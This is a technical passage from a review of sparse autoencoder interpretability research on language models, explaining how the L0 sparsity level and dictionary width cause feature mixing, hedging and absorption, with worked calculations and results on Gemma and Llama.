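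These results show that the usual plot of sparsity against reconstruction can be misleading. In the 50-feature data, autoencoders trained at an L0 of 1 or 2 explained more than twice as much variance as the ground-truth autoencoder, although their directions bore little relation to the features. A training method that always found the correct features would have a lower curve than the others at every L0 below the true one, so the plot would be a reason to reject it. Since the true L0 of a language model is unknown, researchers can't tell which part of the plot to ignore.

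The same effect appears in the much larger SynthSAEBench data. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations between features, explained variance rose and F1 fell slightly.

### Why the correct dictionary is not a minimum

Two theorems in *Sparse but Wrong* show that mixing lowers the loss. Both assume perpendicular features, an encoder that shares its directions with the decoder, and no constant terms.

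The first theorem concerns two features, f₁ and f₂, and two latents, only one of which may fire at a time. Suppose both features have strength 1, f₁ occurs alone with probability P₁, and the two occur together with probability P₁₂. The correct dictionary has no error when one feature occurs alone. When both occur, it leaves one out and has an error of 1, so its expected loss is P₁₂.

Now rotate latent 1 by an angle θ from f₁ towards f₂. It reconstructs f₁ alone a little worse and the combination better:

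L(θ) = P₁ sin²θ + P₁₂ (1 − sin 2θ)

For a small angle θ in radians, the first term rises by about P₁θ² and the second falls by about 2P₁₂θ. If θ is small enough, the decrease is always larger than the increase, however rarely the features occur together. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's numerical example, P₁ and P₁₂ are both 0.4, and the correct dictionary has a loss of 0.4. A latent made of f₁ and f₂ in the proportions 60 to 40, an angle of about 34 degrees, lowers the loss to 0.154, so the correct dictionary is not the global minimum.

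The second theorem extends this to any number of features, with K latents allowed to fire on each input. If an input has more than K active features, at least one active feature j has no latent firing for it, while the latent for some other feature i does fire. Call this event A, and tilt latent i towards feature j by a small amount ε. The loss changes at the rate

dL/dε = −2 · P(A) · E[mᵢmⱼ | A]

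Here mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features. Both are positive, so the rate is negative and the loss falls. The tilt also raises the loss in other ways, but only in proportion to ε², so the decrease is larger when ε is small. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and gradient descent will leave it, as happened in the five-feature experiment. The argument applies to every such pair of features at once, which fits the finding that a low L0 spoils every latent.

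The theorem's condition applies to each input separately, whereas the true L0 is an average over inputs. In data with a true L0 of 11, many inputs have 12 or more active features. A TopK autoencoder with K set to 11 meets the condition on all of those inputs, so some pressure to mix features remains even at the "correct" K. BatchTopK can let more latents fire on those inputs and fewer on simpler ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran their experiments on BatchTopK and JumpReLU and expect the conclusions to hold for TopK as well. The theorem suggests that TopK may be more prone to mixing, because no single K suits every input.

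The second theorem and the experiments disagree about when features mix and whether the mixing is positive or negative. According to the formula, mixing is beneficial whenever features sometimes occur together, and it should always be positive. In the five-feature data, uncorrelated features did not mix at all, and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that a negative correlation reverses the direction of the mixing, but the formula uses a product of two positive strengths, which cannot be negative.

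The constant vector that the theorem leaves out probably accounts for the difference. Suppose feature j has strength 1 and the autoencoder fails to represent it on 10 percent of inputs. The constant can supply the average missing amount, 0.1. If the autoencoder misses feature j on 15 percent of the inputs where latent i fires, latent i can lower the error by adding another 0.05 of j's direction. If it misses j on only 5 percent of them, latent i can lower the error by subtracting 0.05. If misses of j are unrelated to whether latent i fires, the constant is already right and latent i needs no adjustment. The experiments found these three outcomes.

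### With too many firings, many dictionaries fit

When L0 is above the true value, the correct dictionary can still reconstruct every input, but so can incorrect ones.

Suppose two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), never occur together, so the true L0 is at most 1, and two latents have decoder directions along (1, −0.3) and (−0.3, 1). If both latents may fire, 1.1(1, −0.3) + 0.33(−0.3, 1) ≈ (1, 0), and swapping the coefficients gives (0, 1). The error is zero up to rounding, as it is for the correct dictionary, so reconstruction loss alone cannot distinguish the two dictionaries. If only one latent may fire, the first reconstructs (1, 0) with a squared error of about 0.08, and turning its decoder direction towards the feature reduces that error.

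In the 50-feature data, an L0 of 18 produced some mixed latents, but many others were still correct. In the 20-feature test in *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, where the true L0 was 5, an L0 of 6 left some latents slightly wrong and an L0 of 8 left most of them badly wrong. The latents did not systematically absorb the one feature that was correlated with all the others. Latents for rare features degraded first, whereas an L0 that is too low degrades latents for common features first.

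Perpendicular features may make this case look milder than it is. When features overlap heavily, a dictionary that fires many latents may beat the correct one outright, as probably happened in Plascencia's L1 runs.

Plascencia's runs also show that a stronger L1 penalty does not always lower L0. With half of the feature pairs nested, an average input activated 2.4 percent of the features. On an average input, 31 percent of the latents fired at the weakest penalty, and 48 percent fired, with smaller values, at a penalty one hundred times stronger. The directions came closest to the features at a penalty between these two.

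On data as complicated as SynthSAEBench, no L0 makes all the latents correct, so choosing L0 is again partly a trade-off. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that raising L0 on this benchmark increases recall and lowers precision. A latent that fires more readily detects its feature more often when the feature is weak, but it also responds more often to interference from other features. A researcher who wants to find every mention of a topic might accept a somewhat higher L0 than one who needs each firing to be reliable.

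### Starting high and lowering L0 during training

It matters whether training approaches the right L0 from above or below, because a high L0 leaves many latents intact and a low L0 leaves none. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed L0 partway through training on the 50-feature data, lowering it from 20 to 11 led to the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left the autoencoder in a poor local minimum.

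The example with two latents suggests why lowering L0 works. A dictionary that depends on extra firings has the same error as the correct one only while those firings are available. As L0 falls, its error rises above the correct dictionary's, and small changes to its directions gradually reduce that error.

When L0 starts too low and then rises, every latent is already a mixture of features, and common features may have no latent of their own. The additional firings go to other mixtures. Separating the features would require many latents to change together, and the first steps of that change may not lower the loss. This explanation is likely, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Either way, the correct dictionary has the lowest loss at an L0 of 11, so the run that started at 2 failed to find the optimum.

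*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* includes a training run in which the SAE's L0 falls slowly from 10 to 2, on data with a true L0 of 5. The latents are wrong at first, match the features when L0 reaches 5, and become wrong again below that, starting with the latents for common features.

The same work tests a way to avoid choosing a single L0. It trains the autoencoder on the sum of two reconstruction errors, one at a low L0 and one at a high L0. The low-L0 error rules out dictionaries that need extra firings, while the high-L0 error penalises mixing. With a moderate balance between the two, each feature had its own latent but some mixing remained. When the balancing coefficient was raised to 20, the autoencoder recovered all 20 features. This is a single toy experiment, and the method still requires choosing a coefficient whose best value is unknown.

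### Estimating the right L0 from the decoder

Without a list of features, one needs a sign of mixing that is visible in the autoencoder itself. When many latents take in part of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with decoder pairwise cosine similarity, the average absolute cosine over all pairs of decoder directions:

c_dec = 2 / (M(M − 1)) · Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|, summed over all pairs i < j

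Suppose the features are perpendicular, and latents i and j contain shares γᵢ and γⱼ of another feature g. The cosine between the latents is then γᵢγⱼ. If both shares are 0.3, the cosine is 0.09, compared with 0 for correct latents. Negative shares count equally because the formula uses absolute values.

In a language model, features overlap to begin with, so c_dec is never zero. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. No particular value of c_dec therefore marks an autoencoder as good or bad, and one has to compare autoencoders that differ only in L0. The procedure for such a sweep is as follows:

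1. Train autoencoders of the same width on the same data at a wide range of L0 values, with several random starting points for each. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used three per value on language models.
2. For each autoencoder, scale the decoder directions to length 1, multiply the decoder matrix by its own transpose to get all the cosines, and average the absolute values above the diagonal. With 32,768 latents, that is about 537 million pairs.
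3. Plot c_dec against L0. Starting from the low end, look for the elbow, the point where the steep fall stops.
4. Compare the L0 at the elbow with a second kind of evidence, such as sparse probing.

In toy data, c_dec is lowest at the true L0. This remained roughly true when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, so that every feature overlapped with others.

A second measure, also computed from the training activations, subtracts the constant vector c from each activation and projects the result onto each latent's decoder direction. Most features are absent from any one input, so in a correct dictionary most of these projections should be close to zero. If a latent mixes many features, its decoder direction partly overlaps with each of them, so its projections on unrelated inputs are larger and the histogram of all projections is wider around zero.

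To reduce the histogram to one number, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take a batch of B inputs, sort all B × M projections from highest to lowest, and read off the value at position n × B. They call this the nth decoder projection. n has to be below half the width and well above any plausible L0, so that the value comes from latents that should be inactive. They trained autoencoders on the 50-feature data at L0 values from 2 to 25, and this value was lowest at the true L0 of 11 with both n = 12 and n = 18. It was almost flat just above 11. They consider neither measure better and suggest trying both.

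The theorem behind the cosine measure assumes that several latents share the same extra feature, and the measure can miss wrong latents when they don't. For example, latents along f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂ are both wrong, yet they are perpendicular to each other. An extreme case is the featureless autoencoder with two latents per coordinate. In 2,304 dimensions, its c_dec is about 0.0002, far below that of a correct dictionary whose features overlap. It needs an L0 of about 2,304, so the risk is greatest at the high end of a sweep. This is a reason to look for the elbow from the low end instead of taking the curve's lowest point.

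A sweep takes a lot of compute, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find the right L0 within a single run. Their program starts with L0 too high. Every 100 training steps, it estimates how c_dec responded to the last change in L0, averages over the latest ten steps to reduce noise, and passes the estimate to an optimiser that adjusts L0. They also add a small bias towards lower values, meant to keep L0 moving where the c_dec curve is flat.

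The method worked very well on toy data. On language models it needed a lot of tuning, because c_dec reacts to a change in L0 only after many steps and L0 can easily overshoot. If L0 stays below the right value for a while, the autoencoder may not recover.

### Sweeps on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. Each run used 500 million tokens. They computed the decoder projection with n = 16,000 and tested the latents on the sparse probing tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected.

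In both models, the score was high at low L0 and fell steeply until an elbow near L0 200. Sparse probing performance peaked at about the same L0. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, much as in the toy data. The Gemma curve flattened into a long shallow stretch, and its minimum lay somewhere in that stretch, far from any sharp change. The elbow was therefore a better guide to choosing L0 than the minimum.

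The agreement with probing is the best evidence that the method works outside toy data, because probing uses labels that the decoder measures don't use. This evidence is still indirect. A peak in probing performance shows that the latents are more useful at that L0 than at other values, but not that they are correct, because a probe that combines several latents can do well even if each of them is a mixture.

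A third set of runs, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b with a billion tokens each, compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU. For BatchTopK, the projection score was lowest at an L0 of 200 to 250 for every n tested. For JumpReLU, a clear minimum in that range appeared only with n = 16,000. At low L0, both designs had similarly high projection scores and poor probing results. At high L0, JumpReLU's score rose much less than BatchTopK's, and its latents remained much better for probing.

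The difference probably comes from the thresholds, since JumpReLU learns one for each latent, while BatchTopK uses a single threshold that receives no gradient. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that JumpReLU's thresholds became more varied as L0 increased, which is consistent with each threshold settling near the best value for its latent.

Similarly, on their toy data, JumpReLU's L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of the sparsity coefficient λ. They used a recipe from Anthropic that replaces the count of active latents with a smooth approximation, so other versions of JumpReLU may not behave this way. If L0 barely changes over a range of λ, its value there could be a hint about the right L0.

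### One value can be too high and too low at once

The projection histograms for BatchTopK on layer 12 suggest that no single L0 suits every latent. At L0s of 10 and 2,000, the histogram has a wide bell shape around zero, as expected if most latents were mixtures. The peak around zero is much narrower at 200 and narrower still at 750, but at 750 a large hump also appears at projections above 10.

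Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents are cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others are more mixed. This would mean that 200 was too low for the first group and 750 is too high for the second. They have not identified the latents in the hump, so this remains an interpretation of the histogram's shape.

BatchTopK applies one threshold to all latents, and changing L0 only raises or lowers it, so it is plausible that no L0 suits every feature. Suppose that one feature typically has a strength of 2 and another a strength of 10, and that interference in the second feature's latent often reaches 3. A threshold of 4 keeps out the interference but also blocks the weak feature, while a threshold of 1.5 lets both through.

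If so, the weakness of the measure is only part of the reason the minima on real models are broad. Different latents may have their best L0 at different values, and averaging over 32,768 latents would then give a shallow curve. The decoder measures are more reliable for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low than values that are too high, where the score is usually but not always high.

Many published autoencoders may fail even that test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso collected the L0 values of autoencoders on Neuronpedia, a website where researchers share and browse them. Most were below 100, so they conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0. But their estimate of 200 to 250 comes from one layer of one small model at one width, and they ran sweeps on only a few layers. The estimate is a good reason to check a published autoencoder with a low L0, but it is not a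 standard for judging all of them.

The best L0 depends on the autoencoder's width, because an autoencoder with fewer latents than features can represent only some of them. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained only 25 latents on the 50-feature data, they expected the latents to learn the 25 most common features, which together have an L0 of 7.6. c_dec was lowest near 7.6, not near 11. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 of about 25 suited most designs with 4,096 latents, although the true L0 of all 16,384 features is 34. Anyone who changes the width should therefore repeat the sweep. Even at an L0 of 7.6, the 25 latents in the 50-feature experiment contained parts of the features that had no latent, a form of hedging that no choice of L0 removes.

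## Choosing how many latents the dictionary has

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named feature hedging in *Feature Hedging* and traced it to two conditions: the autoencoder has fewer latents than there are features, and a feature that has a latent is correlated with one that has none. Under these conditions, a latent that represents several correlated features badly gives a lower squared error than a latent that represents one of them well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a low L0 causes similar mixing even among features that all have latents.

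Both conditions almost certainly hold in language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model can list every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. Nearly every concept is also correlated with others, if only because they appear in the same kinds of text.

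### One latent for two features

In a simple example, a parent feature f₁ and a child feature f₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, and each has strength 1 whenever it occurs. The parent occurs alone with probability 0.3, both occur with probability 0.1, and otherwise the activation is zero. The autoencoder has one latent and no bias terms. Its encoder and decoder share the same direction (tied weights), a unit vector at an angle t from f₁ towards f₂.

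The latent reconstructs each activation as its projection onto that direction. When the parent occurs alone, the squared error is sin²t. When both features occur, the activation has a squared length of 2 and its projection has a length of cos t + sin t, so the squared error is 2 − (cos t + sin t)², which equals 1 − sin 2t. The expected error is therefore

E(t) = 0.3 sin²t + 0.1 (1 − sin 2t)

This has the same form as the loss for two latents when only one is allowed to fire, because in both cases one latent has to cover two features.

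The correct latent, at t = 0, has an error of 0.100, all from inputs that contain the child. Setting the derivative to zero gives tan 2t = 2/3, so the minimum is at about 16.8 degrees, where the error is about 0.070, or 30 percent lower. Turning the latent to that angle raises the error on the parent alone from 0 to 0.084 and lowers the error on the combination from 1 to 0.445. The parent occurs alone three times as often as the combination, but the decrease is more than six times the increase.

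Linear algebra gives the same answer. For any direction d of length 1, the squared error of the projection is ‖x‖² − (d·x)². Its average is E‖x‖² − dᵀCd, where C = E[xxᵀ] is the second-moment matrix of the activations. Here E‖x‖² is 0.5, and in the coordinates (f₁, f₂) the matrix has the rows

C = (0.4, 0.1), (0.1, 0.1)

The error is lowest when dᵀCd is highest, which happens when d is the leading eigenvector of C, the one with the largest eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are about 0.430 and 0.070, so the remaining error is 0.5 − 0.430 = 0.070. The leading eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0.303), which is 16.8 degrees from f₁. In this example, training the latent amounts to principal component analysis of uncentred data, which finds the direction with the most energy whether or not it is a feature. The parent's direction is an eigenvector only if the off-diagonal entry is zero, which requires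 that the two features never occur together.

Chanin and colleagues plotted this loss with and without an L1 penalty, and the minimum stayed in the same place. An L1 coefficient of 0.1 turns the best direction by less than a fifth of a degree, because the latent's average output is almost the same at either angle. They also swapped the two probabilities, so that the child accompanied the parent three times out of four. The best latent is then about 40 degrees from f₁, close to an equal mixture. Its error is 0.046, compared with 0.300 for the correct latent.

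The first result depends on squaring the error. If the loss were the unsquared length of the error, its expected value for angles up to 45 degrees would be 0.3 sin t + 0.1 (cos t − sin t), which is lowest at t = 0. *Feature Hedging* (2025), an earlier forum post that Chanin and colleagues developed into the paper of the same title, reports the same contrast for similar probabilities. With the unsquared error, the correct latent has the lowest loss as long as the parent usually occurs without the child. When the child is present most of the time, the mixed latent has the lower loss whether or not the error is squared.

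### Which features a latent takes in

Chanin and colleagues also trained single-latent L1 autoencoders, with untied weights and a decoder bias (a constant vector), on two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature f₁ fired on 25 percent of inputs, and they varied only how often f₂ fired with f₁ and without it.

| Relationship | f₂ fires when f₁ is on | f₂ fires when f₁ is off | f₂ in the trained latent | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
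|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | None | No mixing to remove |
| Hierarchical | 20% | Never | Positive | None |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | Positive | Can remove the mixing |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | Negative | None |

A short calculation explains the signs. Suppose the latent outputs 1 whenever f₁ is on and 0 otherwise. The best constant vector is then the average activation when f₁ is off, and the best decoder direction is the difference between the averages with f₁ on and off. The amount of f₂ in the decoder direction is

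P(f₂ | f₁ on) − P(f₂ | f₁ off)

and the amount in the constant vector is P(f₂ | f₁ off).

For independent features the difference is zero, so the latent is clean, but the constant vector contains 0.2 of f₂. Chanin and colleagues measured that value. They describe the constant vector as a latent that is always on, which makes every other feature its child. Including 0.2 of f₂ adds a small error on the 80 percent of inputs without f₂ and reduces the error by a larger amount on the other 20 percent. A constant vector that contains many features is a milder fault than a mixed latent, since nobody interprets it as a concept, but it shouldn't be mistaken for a real offset in the model's activations.

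In the hierarchical case, the constant vector contains no f₂, and the calculation puts 0.2 of f₂ in the latent. The trained latent contained about a quarter as much f₂ as f₁ in both the encoder and the decoder. The eigenvector formula gives a closer value, 0.24, because it allows the latent to output a larger value when both features are on. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help because f₂ never occurs without f₁, so the mixed encoder direction doesn't make the latent fire on any additional inputs.

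With positive correlation, f₂ sometimes occurs alone, and a latent whose encoder direction contains f₂ can fire on those inputs too. The L1 penalty discourages these extra firings. Chanin and colleagues found mixing at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 and none at 0.1, and they expect a strong penalty to work only when the correlation is weak enough. The calculation doesn't fully explain the absence of mixing at the higher coefficient, since it gives f₂ a share of 0.1 in the decoder direction even if the latent never fires on f₂ alone. With anti-correlated features, the latent contains a negative amount of f₂. A negative component in the encoder can only make the latent fire less, so there are no extra firings for the penalty to discourage.

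Dorrell reaches a similar conclusion for an L1 objective with an ideal encoder. A missing feature can stay out of the existing latents if it varies widely enough while each of them is off. "Labrador" doesn't vary while a "dog" latent is off, because it is always absent when "dog" is, so an optimal dictionary must mix the labrador direction into the dog latent even if the two directions are perpendicular. Dorrell's condition becomes easier to meet as the L1 penalty grows, which fits the positively correlated case.

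To confirm that the shortage of latents was the cause, Chanin and colleagues gave the autoencoder a second latent. The autoencoder then learned both features perfectly in the correlated and anti-correlated cases, even with the weak penalty. For hierarchical features, adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

The mixing also occurs with more latents and more missing features. The forum post describes an autoencoder with five latents trained on 20 features. Five fired on about 25 percent of inputs and were uncorrelated with one another, while the other 15 fired on about 10 percent and had random correlations. The latents mainly tracked the five common features, but each contained parts of all the others. Those parts became much larger when the rarer features fired on 15 percent of inputs, so missing features distort the latents more when they are more common.

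### Measuring hedging by adding latents

To detect hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues add latents to a trained autoencoder and look at how the old ones change. If an old latent contains part of a feature and a new latent takes over that feature, the old decoder direction should move along the new one. They call their measure the hedging degree and compute it as follows:

1. Train an autoencoder with L latents. They used 250 million tokens.
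2. Make a copy and add N = 64 latents with random directions.
3. Train both versions for another 250 million tokens on the same data, so that the additional training alone can't explain a difference between them.
4. Scale all decoder directions to length 1. For each original latent i, subtract its direction in the unextended version from its direction in the extended one. The result is δᵢ.
5. Measure how much of δᵢ lies in the space spanned by the new decoder directions, subtract the same quantity for 64 random directions, and average over the original latents.

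In symbols, with P_new and P_rand for the projections onto the two spaces:

h = (1/L) · Σ (‖P_new δᵢ‖ − ‖P_rand δᵢ‖)

The random baseline is needed because even 64 random directions capture part of any change. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b, projecting a vector onto a random 64-dimensional space keeps about 17 percent of its length. Suppose a latent is 16.8 degrees away from its feature, as in the two-feature example, and moves back to it, a distance of about 0.29, once a new latent has taken over the other feature. The baseline for this movement is 17 percent of 0.29, or about 0.05. If the whole movement lies in the space of the new latents, it adds 0.29 − 0.05 = 0.24 to the sum.

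Chanin and colleagues measure changes in the decoder to separate hedging from absorption. Hedging changes a latent's encoder and decoder directions about equally. When a new latent absorbs some of an old latent's cases, the old latent's encoder direction gains a negative component that stops the latent from firing on those cases, but its decoder direction stays the same. They therefore attribute to hedging any movement of the old decoder directions along the new ones that exceeds the random baseline.

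Attributing the hedging degree to missing features may be too strong. Some concepts form a curve instead of a single direction, and several latents can each cover part of it. If new latents join them, the old ones would probably shift to cover shorter parts, which would raise the hedging degree even though no feature had been missing.

The hedging degree also depends on N, the number of added latents, so two values are comparable only if they were computed with the same N. For an autoencoder with 8,192 latents, the hedging degree rose with N until N reached about 250. Chanin and colleagues chose 64 because it is small compared with the model's 2,304 dimensions but large enough to average out the peculiarities of individual new latents.

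### Hedging from 128 to 65,536 latents

Chanin and colleagues ran most of their measurements on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and used Llama-3.2-1b as a second model. They varied the width from 128 to 65,536 latents. The hedging degree was especially high at 4,096 latents or fewer and fell steeply as width increased, but it was still above zero at 65,536. Matryoshka autoencoders have the same problem in their innermost parts, which are themselves narrow autoencoders.

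The measure itself may cause some of the decline. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half, but one of 65,536 by only about 0.1%. In the wide autoencoder, most old latents may be nearly unrelated to any of the 64 new features, which lowers the average even if those latents contain parts of many features that are still missing. A low hedging degree at a large width is therefore weaker evidence of clean latents than the same value at a small width.

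A related experiment in the forum post depends less on this average. It starts with 64 latents on the same layer of Gemma-2-2b and adds 64 at a time until there are 512, training each version on the same 600 million tokens. About 40 to 50 percent of the change in the old decoder directions lay in the space spanned by the new latents, compared with about 2 percent for a random space of the same size. The share fell somewhat as the autoencoder grew. This is strong evidence that the old latents had contained parts of the new ones' features, though only for very narrow dictionaries.

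L0 and the layer affected the hedging degree much less than width did. In BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 between 5 and 200, only very low values increased the hedging degree, and only slightly. This is compatible with the severe damage that a low L0 causes in toy data, because adding latents without allowing more of them to fire leaves that damage in place, so the hedging degree would mostly not reflect it.

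BatchTopK autoencoders had a higher hedging degree than L1 autoencoders. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty removes some of the mixing between positively correlated features, as it did in the two-feature experiment. If so, the newer training methods avoid shrinkage but increase hedging somewhat.

### The CSS latent and the "rel" latent

One case shows the change in individual latents. Chanin and colleagues trained an L1 autoencoder with 8,192 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, added one latent to a copy, and continued training both versions as before. The new latent, number 8192, fires on web-page code that loads CSS, the style sheets that control a page's appearance.

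They then looked for the old latent that had lost the most of the new latent's direction. This was latent 3094, which fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that specifies how a linked file relates to the page. Web pages use "rel" mainly to load CSS, but also for other files. Before CSS had its own latent, the "rel" latent contained part of the CSS direction, just as the parent's latent contained part of the child's direction in the two-feature example.

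A researcher who used the original latent 3094 to study or change how the model handles "rel" would have been working partly with CSS. The latent's strongest examples would not have revealed this, since many of them contain both. The case is only an illustration, because Chanin and colleagues picked the latent with the largest change out of 8,192 and judged both latents by the text on which they fire most strongly.

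### Detecting hedging without more training

Computing the hedging degree requires two further training runs, which take a lot of compute for a large autoencoder. When Chanin and colleagues added latents to older-style L1 autoencoders with a strong penalty, most of the new latents soon died, so they had to lower the penalty and raise it again gradually. They tested nothing wider than 65,536 latents and no model larger than about two billion parameters. Nobody has measured the hedging degree at the scale of the autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet, which has about 500 times as many latents as the widest they tested.

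One substitute that takes little compute is to measure the cosine between each latent's encoder and decoder directions. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, describe hedging as a mismatch between the two. They studied absorption in Pythia-160m, found a median cosine of 0.94 for the latents they examined, and concluded that hedging did not explain their results. But Chanin and colleagues found that hedging affects both directions about equally, so a high cosine can't rule it out, though a low one may point to absorption. In the two-feature example, the tied weights make the cosine exactly 1, but the latent is still 16.8 degrees off.

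The length of the constant vector might also measure hedging, since the vector takes in features that have no latent. If hedging decreases with width, the vector should get shorter. On Gemma-2-2b it did so up to a width of about 2,000 to 4,000 and then grew again, and the forum post's explanations for this are speculative. In Gemma Scope, a collection of published autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, the vector generally gets shorter with width, but its length also depends on L0. The length is therefore not currently a usable measure of hedging.

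### No natural width

Considering hedging alone, a wider dictionary is better, but no particular width is the right one. Dorrell shows that under an L1 objective, a wider dictionary can keep dividing concepts until each activation is explained by a single latent. Suppose two perpendicular latents each output 1 on some input, so their L1 norm is 2. A new latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with an output of 1.41, which lowers the loss. With the loss as defined here, a new latent can improve an optimal dictionary as long as some activation has a reconstruction error with norm greater than λ/2. Splitting therefore doesn't stop when every feature has a latent.

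Extra latents may not represent the missing features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points on a circle. The additional latents divided the circle into shorter arcs, which reduced the loss slightly. If a language model represents some common concepts as curves or surfaces, an autoencoder might use extra latents for them instead of for rarer features, which would still leak into other latents.

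Reconstruction error is a poor guide here too. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted the effect of width and sparsity on reconstruction in 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders, covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The benefit of width varied by layer. At six layers, they had enough widths to estimate the error that would remain however wide the autoencoder became. They link this floor to the curvature of the surface on which the activations lie. If error stops falling as width increases, it may therefore have reached such a floor, which doesn't show that every feature has a latent.

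It is also unclear how much hedging contributes to the poor performance of sparse autoencoders. Chanin and colleagues suspect that it is one of the main reasons supervised probes do better. If so, wider autoencoders, which hedge less, should do noticeably better on probing, but width made little difference in tests by Kantamneni and colleagues. Hedging could still be a main reason if greater width also makes another problem worse, and it does make feature absorption worse.

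## Why sparsity makes general latents miss specific cases

Feature absorption can happen only when a specific concept has its own latent, so it gets worse as a dictionary gets wider. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption* and explained it with the word "short". On that token, a language model represents both "short" and "starts with S", so a correct dictionary would fire two latents. A trained dictionary may instead fire only the "short" latent, whose decoder direction also contains the "starts with S" direction. The reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active latent, but the "starts with S" latent does not fire on a word that starts with S.

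The gap is easy to overlook because people usually interpret a latent by reading the text on which it fires, and every token it fires on does start with S. The exceptions appear only if someone checks the tokens on which it should have fired. Chanin and colleagues consider this especially risky when a latent has to catch every case of a behaviour, such as bias or deception.

### What the encoder and decoder learn

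| Latent | Encoder responds to | Decoder adds |
|---|---|---|
| General latent, correct | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| Specific latent, correct | "short" | "short" |
| General latent, after absorption | "starts with S", except on "short" | "starts with S" |
| Specific latent, after absorption | "short" | "short" and "starts with S" |

A small calculation shows why training favours the absorbed pair. Suppose the parent feature f₁ ("starts with S") and the child feature f₂ ("short") are perpendicular unit vectors, and each has strength 1 whenever it occurs. The parent occurs on 25 percent of inputs. The child occurs on 5 percent, always with the parent, so the parent occurs alone on 20 percent.

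With one correct latent per feature, only the parent's latent outputs 1 when the parent occurs alone, and both latents output 1 when the child is also present. The expected L1 norm and expected L0 are both 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30.

In the absorbed pair, the general latent has the encoder direction f₁ − f₂, so it outputs 1 on f₁ and 1 − 1 = 0 on f₁ + f₂. The specific latent has the unit-length decoder direction (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and outputs √2 ≈ 1.41 to reconstruct f₁ + f₂. The expected L1 norm is now 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 ≈ 0.271, and L0 is 0.25. Both pairs reconstruct every input perfectly, so a penalty on either L1 or L0 favours the absorbed pair.

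Absorption makes a latent's encoder and decoder directions differ. The general latent's encoder direction must contain a negative amount of f₂ so that the latent outputs less on f₁ + f₂ than on f₁, but its decoder direction is still exactly f₁. The specific latent's decoder direction contains f₁, but its encoder only has to detect f₂. In this example, the cosine between encoder and decoder directions is 0.71 for both latents. The cosine is lower for a general latent that misses more cases. With nine perpendicular child features, the general latent's encoder direction is f₁ minus the nine child directions, and the cosine is 0.32.

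Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty even when the features are not perpendicular. A single latent for both features outputs the length of f₁ + f₂, which is less than the total output of two correct latents because one side of a triangle is always shorter than the other two together. Dorrell's result that an optimal L1 dictionary cannot contain correct latents for both a parent and its child also holds at any angle above zero. Absorption avoids this conflict by replacing the parent "starts with S" with "starts with S but is not 'short'", which never occurs together with "short".

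Trained dictionaries apparently do not always reach this optimum. Dorrell gives examples of latents that break the condition, including one for French loan words. It fires throughout French Wikipedia, including every time a latent for a grammatical word such as "as" or "like" fires.

### With a fixed number of firings, absorption lowers the error

Absorption improves sparsity under an L1 penalty. TopK and BatchTopK have no sparsity penalty, but they still favor absorption because it improves reconstruction. Suppose only one latent can fire on each input. The correct pair must then omit one feature whenever both occur, which gives an error of 1 on 5 percent of inputs, or 0.05 on average. The absorbed pair never needs a second latent, so its error is 0.

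Training can reach the absorbed pair in small steps. If the specific latent adds f₂ plus a share δ of f₁, the expected error is 0.05(1 − δ)², which falls as soon as δ rises above zero. The same situation arises in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example of two latents with one firing between them, where tilting one latent lowered the loss from 0.4 to 0.154. An absorbed pair would lower it to 0.

With BatchTopK at an average of 0.30 firings, the correct pair also reconstructs perfectly, so the two solutions tie. At 0.25, the correct pair has an error of 0.05 and the absorbed pair still has none. An exact tie is unlikely in a language model, because the autoencoder can almost always use a spare firing to represent something else.

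In a TopK autoencoder, the general latent can miss specific cases without any change to its encoder, because only the k largest values are kept. On f₁ + f₂, a general latent with encoder direction f₁ has a value of 1, which ranks below the specific latent's 1.41 and can be dropped. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, using tokens on which a more specific latent fired and the general one did not. With k = 20, the general latent's value before selection was positive on 85 to 96 percent of these tokens, compared with 2 to 12 percent for a random latent.

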